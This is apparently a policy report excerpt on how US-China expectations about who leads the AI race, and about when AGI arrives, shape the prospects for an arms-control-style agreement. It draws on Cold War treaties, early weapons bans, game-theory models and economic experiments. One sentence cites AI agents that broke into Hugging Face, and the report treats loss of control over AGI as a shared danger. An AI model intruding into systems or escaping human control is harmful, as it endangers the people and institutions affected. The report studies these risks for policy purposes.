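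It is harder to say whether Moscow would have accepted a better offer. An American interviewed for the public broadcaster WGBH recalled senior Soviet officials telling him that their government would have agreed to a test ban even though only the United States had tested a MIRV. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs. He quotes William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, who called the failure to ban them a fateful decision but doubted that Nixon could have pushed a ban past the Pentagon and then persuaded Moscow. Neither account settles the question, because the Soviet officials were recalling their hopes and Hyland was defending people he had worked for.

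The American lead was brief. Smith's agency had warned Nixon in 1969 that the Soviet Union could be putting eight warheads on its largest missiles by 1978, and the Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974. In April 1973 Kissinger warned Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. In May he suggested freezing Soviet tests on land-based missiles while the United States kept the MIRVs it had, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two sides provisionally agreed on an equal ceiling of 1,320 missile launchers with MIRVs, which left both free to build many more warheads.

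Nixon's refusal only partly fits the pattern of an expected winner refusing a limit and regretting it, because it came from fear about launchers as well as confidence about warheads. He and Kissinger thought they were losing ground, since the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 new missiles a year, and MIRVs were their cheapest answer. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, describes the higher Soviet launcher ceilings as a way to balance the American advantage in technology. At the same summit, Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which bound each country to no more than two missile defence sites. Neither country had a clear lead in missile defence.

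### Mining the deep seabed

In the 1970s several groups of Western companies, with American firms among the most advanced, planned to mine metal-rich nodules from the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. Meanwhile, governments were negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which they adopted in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4. The convention made these minerals "the common heritage of mankind" and created an international authority to license mining.

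The terms were hard on whoever was ahead in seabed mining. A company that applied for a site had to set aside a second one for the authority or for developing countries. The authority could require the company to sell its technology to the authority's mining enterprise. Production limits protected countries that mined the same metals on land. A later conference could change the rules by a three-quarters majority, even for states that disagreed. The United States voted against the convention, and in July 1982 President Reagan announced that he would not sign it. He objected to the mining rules but accepted most of the rest.

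By the mid-1980s metal prices had fallen and the companies had shelved their plans. With no profits in sight, governments found it easier to compromise, much as Young's argument would predict. A 1994 agreement dropped the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined. The Clinton administration signed, and Germany and the United Kingdom, which had also stayed out, joined the revised treaty.

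Better mining terms won over the president, but the United States never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 2012, 34 senators opposed it, just enough to block ratification. Many of them objected to giving an international body any authority over Americans, and no change to the mining terms could meet that objection.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, and the American arm of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. The head of the seabed authority and China's foreign ministry both objected that a state could not authorise this on its own. In January 2026 the American agency in charge changed its rules so that companies could apply at the same time to explore and to mine.

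One aim of Trump's order was to counter China's influence over seabed minerals. China held more exploration contracts with the authority than any other country. In 1982 the United States had stayed out because it expected its companies to lead, but by 2025 it was also afraid of falling behind.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed limiting them. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear materials everywhere, from the mine to the reactor. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

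Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and would discuss controls separately. He also refused to give up the veto. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

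Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States disposed of them, its scientists would still have known how to make more. Under Gromyko's plan the United States would have given up its monopoly before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. As with MIRVs, each side wanted the other to make the risky move first.

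The United States led, but it was not clearly willing to be bound. Historians disagree about how seriously Washington meant the offer, and the terms required little of it until everyone else had complied. American officials also had reason to think they could wait. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949.

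### Which terms each side refuses

The United States led, or expected to lead, in all three cases, so they can't show whether other leaders would behave the same way. It has also refused limits when it expected to be worse off under them, as it did with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The terms in these cases explain the refusals better than each state's place in the race does.

| Terms | Who had reason to refuse | Where they appeared |
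|---|---|---|
| A test ban once the leader has nearly finished testing | The follower | American MIRV offer, 1970 |
| A ban that leaves the follower free to test | The leader | Soviet MIRV offer, 1970 |
| Inspections first, with the leader disarming later | The follower | Baruch's plan, 1946 |
| The leader disarms first, with controls left for later | The leader | Gromyko's plan, 1946 |
| Forced sale of technology, and rules that a majority can change | The expected leader | Seabed rules, 1982 |

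A state that is behind has reason to refuse terms that lock in the gap, and a state that is ahead has reason to refuse terms that close it without compensation. A skilled negotiator can therefore write an offer that the rival has to turn down, so a formal refusal doesn't show which government was less willing to accept limits. If Washington asked for inspections of Chinese data centres now and promised to discuss caps later, it would be repeating the sequence Baruch proposed. Beijing would be repeating the one Gromyko proposed if it insisted that the United States lift its chip controls before any inspector arrived.

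Two experts appeared to differ in the autumn of 2026 on how the American lead affects the prospects for cooperation. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more leeway to approve talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. According to VOA, he also thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

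These readings are compatible, because a leader risks almost nothing by talking but could lose its lead under a cap. Together they describe a confident leader and a hopeful follower, which may be enough to prevent a deal. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and Washington puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent while Beijing puts its own at 50. If racing would do each side harm equal to 15, Washington wants at least 65 and Beijing at least 35, which uses up the whole prize. Only Washington expects to win, yet if either side became slightly more confident, no split would satisfy both. If both came to think that the risk of losing control had raised the harm from racing to 25, Washington would accept 55 and Beijing 25, leaving 20 to bargain over.

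## How the expected date of AGI changes the incentive to cooperate

Two governments could agree about who is likely to win the race and how bad a loss of control would be, and still disagree about a treaty because one expects AGI in two years and the other in twenty. A government's timeline is the date, or range of dates, when it expects AGI to arrive. A short timeline means the benefits of winning would come sooner, and it leaves less time to negotiate or to punish a state that cheats. It usually also makes it clearer who is ahead, and states find it easier to agree on fair rules when they are uncertain about that. But a short timeline also makes the danger easier to believe in. A long timeline gives states time to build trust, but it also gives them an excuse to delay talks.

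### Why a short wait weakens a promise

In the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, a state gets 5 a year if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. If the two states choose only once, both race. If they choose again every year, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. The simplest arrangement is a "grim trigger", in which both hold back until one races, and after that both race permanently.

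A state that breaks this arrangement gets 5 instead of 3 in the year it cheats, and 1 instead of 3 in every later year. Cheating is better only if the state cares little enough about those later years. Political scientists call the influence of expected later dealings on a choice today the shadow of the future. If a state gives each year a weight of *w* compared with the year before, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *w*) and cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so restraint is at least as good when *w* is 0.5 or more.

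Governments value later benefits less than present ones, and a discount of 5 per cent a year would give next year's benefits a weight of 0.95. AGI might also end the game before anyone could punish a state that cheated. If AGI has a one in twenty chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is 20 years and the game has a 0.95 probability of continuing into the next year. The combined weight is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is easily enough to sustain restraint. If AGI has a one in two chance each year, the expected wait is two years and the combined weight is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, which is slightly too low to sustain it.

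These sums assume that a cheat enjoys a whole year before its rival finds out and responds. If the rival responded within three months, the cheat would gain for only a quarter as long, and what matters would be the weight on the next quarter. Spreading the yearly weight evenly over four quarters gives these results:

| Expected wait for AGI | Weight if the rival takes a year to respond | Weight if it takes three months |
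|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 5 years | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 2 years | 0.475 | 0.83 |

With these payoffs, restraint therefore survives a two-year expected wait if states detect and answer a breach within about 11 months. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a general version of this condition, in which only the product of the discount rate and the time needed to detect and answer a breach matters. If a government thinks the game is twice as likely to end in any given month, breaches must be detected and answered in roughly half the time.

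Cooperation is also easier because nobody knows the exact date of AGI. If both states knew that AGI would arrive in 2031, neither could punish the other for cheating in the final year, so both would cheat then. Knowing this, neither would have anything to lose by cheating in 2030, and so on back to the present. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Fearon gives it little practical weight because the conclusion fails if the assumptions change slightly, for example if the two sides don't share certain knowledge of the final date.

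### When arrival pays a prize

So far, the arrival of AGI has only ended the game. But both states are racing because they think it would also benefit the winner. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) includes that benefit, first in a game that the states play once and then in one that continues until one of them succeeds.

In the single game, each of two identical countries picks a baseline or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. Accelerating means moving resources away from reducing risks. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*, from using the technology once it exists. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates,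 both lose an amount, *c*, because of the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

Suppose that being first is worth 400 more than being second, and that a country which holds back while its rival accelerates still has a 25 per cent chance of winning. If the rival holds back, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 100, but also brings the cost *c*. If *c* is below 100, accelerating is the better choice and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 100, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

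If one country is already accelerating, both bear *c* whatever the other does. Accelerating too raises the other country's chance from 25 to 50 per cent without adding to *c*, so it accelerates however large *c* is. Abraham and colleagues stress verification even when both governments are badly frightened, because a frightened government that suspects its rival of accelerating will accelerate too.

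Abraham and colleagues also model a longer game, in which AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability. Until it does, the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress, which depend on the pace each country chooses. When each country commits to a single pace until the end, Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because the returns before AGI matter more.

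That finding depends on whether restraint or acceleration yields more during the wait. If restraint yields more while the rival holds back, a long wait favors restraint, because the country that accelerates gives up more years of good returns. But in the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone yields 5 a year and restraint yields 3. With those figures and the same prize, the RAND condition gives the opposite result. For restraint to hold, *c* must exceed 102 if the expected wait is two years, and 138 if it is 20. Because the rival never responds in this version, a longer wait means more years of profitable cheating.

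In the other version, a country can respond to what its rival did in earlier rounds, using the same grim trigger. Abraham and colleagues find that if AGI is unlikely enough in each round, both countries will hold back as long as this leaves them better off in the meantime than if both raced. The closer AGI seems, the more the outcome depends on the size of the prize, the danger, and how much acceleration improves a country's odds.

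The paper does not assign numbers to these quantities. The table below uses its formula to calculate the smallest shared cost of acceleration, *c*, at which restraint holds. This calculation is new and assumes yearly returns of 3, 1 and 5, no discounting of later years, and the same gain of 100 from breaking restraint in the year that AGI arrives.

| Expected wait for AGI | If the rival takes a year to respond | If it takes three months |
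|---|---|---|
| 20 years | none needed | none needed |
| 10 years | none needed | none needed |
| 5 years | 15 | none needed |
| 3 years | 32 | 6 |
| 2 years | 50 | 14 |

If AGI is 10 or 20 years away, fear of retaliation is enough to restrain two governments, even if neither worries about AI safety. If it is two years away, both must believe that acceleration does substantial shared harm. As arrival within the year becomes certain, the harm they must expect rises to 100, as in the single game, because nobody has time to retaliate. A nearer date makes restraint depend less on the threat of retaliation and more on fear of the technology. Faster detection still helps a great deal, but with a prize this large it is no longer enough by itself to sustain restraint when AGI is two years away.

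Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies the race. It keeps the chance of AGI the same every round, though in a real race that chance would probably rise as knowledge accumulated. It assumes that both countries know everything relevant and hold the same beliefs about the risks and rewards. It also leaves out the possibility that the second country to build AGI could learn enough from the first one's mistakes to do better, which would reduce the reward for haste.

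When power is at stake, caring more about the future can make a state less willing to restrain itself. If a state expects its rival's AGI to make the rival far stronger, it has a reason to act while it still can, because the rival can't convincingly promise not to use that strength. The more the state cares about the years after AGI, the stronger that reason becomes.

### Whether a visible danger slows the race

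In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a dilemma that applies to any treaty on a new technology. A technology's effects are hard to predict until it is well developed and widely used, and by then it is hard to control. A government that expects AGI in 20 years may see no danger worth a treaty. One that expects AGI in two years can look at systems that already do alarming things, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

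*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not slow the race while the winner still takes everything. Standard investment theory advises a company that faces great uncertainty to wait, because waiting lets it avoid an expensive mistake. In Tan's model of a race between two sovereign states, this advantage disappears because a state that waits would suffer from its rival's disaster as much as from its own. The loss from a disaster is therefore on both sides of the comparison between deploying now and waiting, so it cancels out. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the suicide region, both states deploy early even though the investment has a negative value once they count the risk.

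The danger cancels out of a state's decision to race if its rival will race anyway, as in the RAND model. It does not cancel out if the rival is holding back, because accelerating then creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. An accident that served as a warning would therefore do little to stop a race in which each side assumed the other would keep racing, but it could persuade two states that were still holding back to continue. This means that the timing of the accident may matter as much as its size.

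Tan finds that waiting would become worthwhile again if coming second were worth something, or if whoever caused a disaster bore much more of the cost than everyone else. An agreement to share the benefits of AGI would make second place worth something. Liability for a disaster is hard to imagine if it kills the people who would collect the damages, but it makes more sense for accidents that leave governments and courts intact.

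### Short races and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines how the length of a race affects whether developers take precautions. In its simulated population of 100, developers imitate others who are doing well instead of calculating the best strategy, so the model shows which habits spread.

In the model, pairs of developers race through several steps towards "AI supremacy" in some field. At every step they share the income from the products they have already built, and whoever takes the last step wins a much larger prize. Developers who take precautions pay a small cost and move at normal speed. Careless developers move faster, but a setback may wipe out all their gains, and if their carelessness is discovered they lose that step's income. Some developers always take precautions and some never do. A third type, the copier, takes precautions at first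 and then does whatever its rival did in the previous step.

In the main example, developers share an income of 4 at each step, and the prize is 10,000. Over 100 steps, the prize averages 100 a step, so income hardly matters. Over a million steps, it averages 0.01 a step, so income matters far more than the prize. Han and colleagues call a race short if the prize dominates and long if income does, so a race lasting many years can still count as short if current products earn very little.

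In a short race, two careless developers reach the prize sooner than two careful ones but risk a setback that loses them everything. If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, both would do better with precautions once the chance of a setback exceeded 33 per cent. But precautions become the norm only when it exceeds 78 per cent. Between those figures, everyone would gain if all developers were careful, yet most become careless. Han and colleagues think regulators should step in within this range. They think regulation would do harm below 33 per cent, because speed benefits the developers as a group, and would change nothing above 78 per cent.

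Copiers do badly in a short race, since a rival that is always careless gets ahead in the first step and wins the prize. In a long race, copiers answer a careless developer with carelessness of their own over thousands of steps, and carelessness becomes rare when setbacks or discovery are likely enough. This is the shadow of the future again, except that developers respond to it by imitating others instead of calculating. Monitoring matters little in short races, because losing a step of income is trivial compared with the prize, but in long races it is one of the main influences on how developers behave.

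Han and colleagues also find that long races can produce too much caution, and suggest that regulators should then encourage risk-taking. This would be bad advice about AGI, because a loss of control would hurt everyone. In the main version of their model, a setback hurts only the careless developer. Another version spreads the harm among the racers, but neither counts harm to people outside the race. The payoff formulas also assign no risk of a setback to a copier that has turned careless, which makes copying look safer than it is.

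The problem gets worse as more developers join the race. In a large group at least one developer is likely to be careless, and in a short race that developer wins, so careful behaviour fails to spread under a wider range of conditions, even though it would be better for everyone. In a later article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) concluded that regulators should pay most attention to the races that will end soonest. This is awkward for governments, because a short time to AGI makes a rule urgent but also hard to enforce.

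### Why a distant date can delay a deal

A long wait for AGI can make cooperation harder as well as easier. In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union expected to deal with each other for decades, but the period was not a good one for arms control. Fearon explains that states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which one to choose. The longer they expect an agreement to last, the more it is worth holding out for better terms.

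In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals, each better for one of them. Both prefer either deal to none, but neither wants to give way. Each day without a deal leaves both worse off, and the bargaining ends when one of them concedes. If both care a lot about the future, they hold out for longer, because winning the better deal brings a long stream of benefits and giving way today is hardly better than giving way next month. In one example, winning the dispute is worth 20 per cent more than losing it, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even in the slowest case, the states settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time.

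Fearon also considers states that don't know how badly the other side needs a deal. Each can then delay to show that it can manage without one, and the average time to agreement in his example is about 1.08 divided by the discount rate. This report estimates the effect of a nearer AGI by adding its yearly chance of arrival to a 5 per cent discount rate, assuming that AGI would make the deal worthless. With an expected wait of 20 years for AGI, the states bargain for about 11 years on average. With an expected wait of two years, they bargain for about two, nearly the whole wait.

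Fearon warns that this result is less certain when states can choose among many intermediate compromises, because bargaining theory gives no clear answer in that case. His historical evidence is preliminary and does not test the result. He quotes a 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that this bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles thought waiting favored the United States, and an American president who thinks export controls will widen the country's AI lead every year has a similar reason to wait.

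Trade talks show that a firm deadline can bring concessions. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the main concessions only in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, they let the American deadline pass more than once because they expected Congress to extend it. AGI would be a firm deadline, but nobody knows when it will arrive. This uncertainty helps states keep an agreement, since none can identify the last safe moment to cheat. But it also makes an agreement harder to reach, because states don't know how long they can put off concessions.

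States may also have so little hope of enforcing a deal that they don't bargain seriously. In that case, Fearon expects them to discuss ways of monitoring, sign vague agreements for political reasons, or not talk at all. The declarations on AI since 2023 look much like the vague agreements he describes. If states signed them because they had little hope of enforcing anything stronger, better inspections would start serious bargaining over terms, and the delays that come with it.

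Major arms agreements have taken very different amounts of time:

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | Years in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1957 | 1963 | 1963 | 6 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 5 |
| SALT I agreements | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 | 3 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1981 | 1987 | 1988 | 7 |
| START I | 1982 | 1991 | 1994 | 12 |
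| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | 17 |
| New START | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2 |

The process typically takes about six years. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, there is a 26 per cent chance that it arrives before a six-year process ends. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, there is a 98 per cent chance that it does.

These totals exaggerate the work involved, because governments often stopped talking. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1983 and stayed away for more than a year. The test ban took six years largely because Washington and Moscow were arguing about inspections for a ban on all tests. Fearon notes that serious work on the limited version began only in July 1963, and the three governments finished the text that month. The limited ban covered tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each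 side could detect from outside the other's territory. Negotiators finished New START quickly because it reused definitions and inspection methods from START I.

An AI agreement could be negotiated as quickly as the limited test ban if it restricted only things that outsiders can already observe. AI negotiators can't yet borrow definitions, as New START's negotiators did, because the two governments haven't agreed on what a frontier model is. The governments could agree on definitions while AGI seems far away, even if neither wanted a cap, and this would shorten any later negotiation.

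### What forecasters and governments expect

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ enough to change all these results. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Brundage's forecast also pointed to 2027, while Kreps, writing in the same collection, assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away.

Surveys of researchers give a similar spread. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, compared with a 50 per cent date of 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116. The survey is old for a fast-moving field and is better evidence of how unstable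 forecasts are than of when AGI will arrive.

The same expected date can also describe very different risks. In the calculations above, an expected wait of 20 years means a one in twenty chance of AGI every year, including next year. A government that is sure AGI will arrive in exactly 20 years has the same expected wait, but it faces almost no danger of the game ending suddenly for a long time. A government that takes the 2023 survey seriously should worry about the 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2027 as well as the median date.

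Neither Washington nor Beijing has published an official estimate of when AGI will arrive, and American officials have disagreed about it. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in March 2025 that systems fitting the term AGI were quite likely to arrive during Trump's second term. Five months later David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI at the time, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. Trump has talked about winning without giving a year, and his claim that China is about a year behind refers to the gap between the two countries, not to how far away AGI is.

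China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and companies should use AI by 2027 and 2030, with an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models and China on spreading them through its economy. China's approach would make sense for a government that thought AGI was distant, but also for one that thought AGI was near and couldn't buy enough chips to build it first. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the plans about when Chinese leaders expect AGI.

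### When rivals expect different dates

Suppose Washington expects AGI in about two years and Beijing in about 20. With the original payoffs and a year's delay in responding, Beijing's weight on the next year is 0.90 and Washington's is 0.475, so Beijing would keep an agreement and Washington would break it. Beijing would race too if it knew Washington's timeline, but otherwise it would hold back for a year while Washington raced. A deal therefore has to give the government with the shorter timeline enough reason to comply. Cutting the response time to three months would be enough here, because it would raise Beijing's weight to 0.97 and Washington's to 0.83.

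The two governments would also disagree about how much a cap made them give up. Beijing would put the chance of AGI arriving in the next five years at only 23 per cent, while Washington would put it at 97 per cent. Beijing might readily sign a five-year ban on building AGI because it thought it was giving up very little. Washington would think it was giving up almost everything, and would sign only if it was frightened of what it was about to build. Disagreement about the date can make a deal easier if the government with the shorter timeline is also the more worried one, but could prevent a deal if that government is confident instead.

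A cap on training also restricts ordinary AI products, and a government that expected no AGI for decades would notice that drawback first. If Beijing held that view, it might see an urgent American proposal as another attempt to hold back Chinese industry, like the export controls. To convince Beijing that the American fear was real, Washington would have to explain why it thought AGI was close, and the best evidence would be the abilities of unreleased American models. Beijing might then see the danger, but it would also learn how close this valuable technology was and how far behind China had fallen.

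## Evidence on timing from early weapons bans, experiments and simulations

In the models, the effect of a distant AGI on an agreement depends on assumed payoffs. Past behaviour offers a rougher check. Governments have sometimes banned a weapon before any army used it widely, and researchers have tested whether people cooperate against a danger whose size or date they don't know. None of these cases involved AGI, and some involved students playing for a few dozen euros, so this evidence can make parts of the theory more or less believable but can't settle it.

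### Bombs from balloons

In December 1898 Russia circulated a programme for the first Hague Peace Conference that included a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons on a small scale, mostly to watch the enemy, and nobody could steer one well enough to hit a target. William Crozier, an American army captain at the conference, opposed a permanent ban, arguing that the delegates had no experience with the weapon and that a more accurate version might shorten wars. The conference agreed to a five-year ban.

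The declaration committed its members to little. According to the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, it applied only in a war between members and stopped applying as soon as a non-member joined either side. Most of the great powers joined, but Britain did not. The ban took effect in September 1900 and expired in September 1905.

By the time governments met again at The Hague in 1907, Count Zeppelin had flown his airships, the Wright brothers had flown an aeroplane and the French army had an airship of its own. *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, a legal history on the Swedish site lagen.nu, finds that this progress made many states, especially the great powers, more reserved about a ban. Belgium proposed renewing it. *The Peace Convention*, a cable in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, reported the committee vote that August.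 Thirty states supported Belgium, five opposed it, including France and Russia, and nine abstained. Germany was among the thirty, but only on condition that everyone else agreed, so France's opposition meant that Germany was not committed to the ban.

Britain had changed sides. Its delegate, Lord Reay, told the committee that land and sea were enough for military operations and that it would be better to leave the air free. As an island that relied on its navy for protection, Britain had more to lose from aircraft than its neighbours did, which probably explains the change better than a growing desire for peace.

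The conference adopted the renewal anyway. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907), lists 27 states that signed in 1907 and 22 that ever became bound. Britain and the United States were the only great powers among them. France, which the database records as a member of the first ban, stayed out of the second, as did Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan. In 1911 Italian airmen bombed Ottoman forces in Libya, and a few years later German airships bombed British cities. Neither country broke the declaration, because neither had joined it. The declaration was to run until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force.

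This history fits Young's argument that governments agree more easily when they can't predict who will gain from a rule. In 1899 nobody knew which country would lead in the air, and most governments accepted a ban. By 1907 the likely leaders were clearer, and the countries making progress refused. Negotiating early helped governments reach an agreement but didn't help them keep it.

The 1899 ban on bombing from the air would probably have failed even without its five-year limit. The same conference also banned shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas, and that ban had no expiry date. Germany, France and Britain had all joined it by 1907, and all of them fired gas shells in the First World War. A treaty signed while AGI looked decades away would face a similar test once AGI was close. But governments would have a reason to keep it that they lacked for the bombing ban, because a government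 that lost control of an AGI would endanger itself.

### Weapons that were already within reach

Two later bans have lasted much longer, although the weapons were much closer when governments agreed to give them up.

By the early 1960s both superpowers could have put a nuclear bomb in orbit. The United States exploded a nuclear bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962. But an orbiting bomb would have been a poor weapon, because it would have passed over its target only at certain times and been harder to aim, guard and maintain than a missile in a silo. American officials had decided that they didn't want any, and in October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in January 1967, made this a legal duty. China joined in 1983, and the treaty now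 has more than 110 members.

The treaty gives no country the right to inspect another's satellites. The Soviet Union soon came close to breaching it with a missile designed to put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had gone once round the Earth. It kept these missiles on duty from 1969 until the early 1980s. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence, announced the programme in November 1967 and said that it didn't violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. The ban survived partly because the United States read it narrowly. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. Nobody has publicly shown that any country has put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

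Blinding lasers were even closer to deployment when governments banned them. In 1995 the US Army was preparing to field a rifle-mounted laser that could damage sensors and eyes, and a Chinese state company was advertising a laser at arms fairs, claiming it could injure eyes from a few kilometres away. The Red Cross had campaigned against such weapons for years. The Pentagon reversed its position that autumn and cancelled the rifle laser, and in October governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol banning the use and sale of lasers designed to blind people permanently. China joined in 1998 and the United States in 2009. No army is known to have used these weapons widely since.

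The protocol limited armed forces very little. It doesn't forbid research or production, and it allows lasers that measure distance or disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if they blind somebody by accident. Armed forces kept the lasers they valued and gave up blinding weapons, which would have horrified voters at home and added little to what a rifle could already do.

In these cases, a weapon's usefulness explains the fate of its ban better than how far off the weapon was. Three bans are a small sample, and anyone looking for lasting treaties will tend to find weapons that nobody missed. Still, they suggest that a distant arrival date helps mainly because states don't yet know how useful a technology will be, and that this advantage ends once they find out. American officials already expect AGI to be extremely useful, so a cap on AI training is more like the balloon ban than the laser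 ban. A rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch is closer to the laser ban and might last for the same reason, since generals don't want to hand that decision to a machine.

### A danger that nobody can locate

Distant dangers are usually also vague. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied how vagueness affects cooperation in a game played by 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They had climate change in mind but never mentioned it to the players.

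The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy 20 poker chips, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1. Every chip in the common pot paid each of the ten players 5 cents, but if the pot ended up with fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding. They then all contributed once, at the same time.

If the other nine players each put in 15 chips, the tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and save that player €15, so there is no reason to cheat and the game is a trust dilemma. In another version, a computerised wheel picked the threshold from between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had contributed. Each extra chip in that range lowered the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player, on top of the 5 cents it still paid each of them. A player would spend €1 to get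 back 20 cents, although the group would get €2 in total. Uncertainty about the threshold had turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions with ten groups each, and the results followed the theory closely:

| What the players didn't know | Average chips in the pot | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 156 | 10 of 10 |
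| The threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who didn't know the threshold also promised more. They proposed an average target of about 166 chips but delivered less than half of it, and at least three quarters of them gave less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, keeping a pledge was in the players' interest, and 98 per cent gave at least what they had pledged.

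Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure how close a disaster was, but not when they were unsure how bad it would be. This is a problem for a cap on training, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to build a system that escapes human control. Two governments that agreed the risk was real could still each conclude that one more training run was probably safe. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperate when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fail when it is wide, with a sharp change in between. This gives some support to the idea that a nearer AGI could help cooperation. If researchers can estimate the threshold more precisely as they approach it, agreement may become easier late in the race, when there is least time to negotiate. Even an uncertain threshold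 seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later paper, reports that players cooperate more when they know a threshold exists somewhere than when there isn't one.

The students chose once and couldn't see or respond to a breach, which put them in a harder position than two governments. But no player gained by finishing ahead of the others, so the game was easier in that it had no counterpart to a government's fear of losing to its rival.

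### Rewards that arrive late

A long wait for AGI also changes who benefits from restraint. Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, gave each player in groups of six €40 and asked each group to pool €120 for climate protection. If a group reached the target, its members earned a further €45 each, and if it failed, they would very probably lose that reward. Players kept whatever they didn't contribute, so giving less always brought an immediate gain.

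Some groups would receive their reward for success a day later and others seven weeks later. For the remaining 11 groups, the researchers would spend the money on planting oak trees, which would help the climate decades later but give the players nothing. None of those 11 groups reached the target, though one got as far as €116. The seven-week delay reduced cooperation less.

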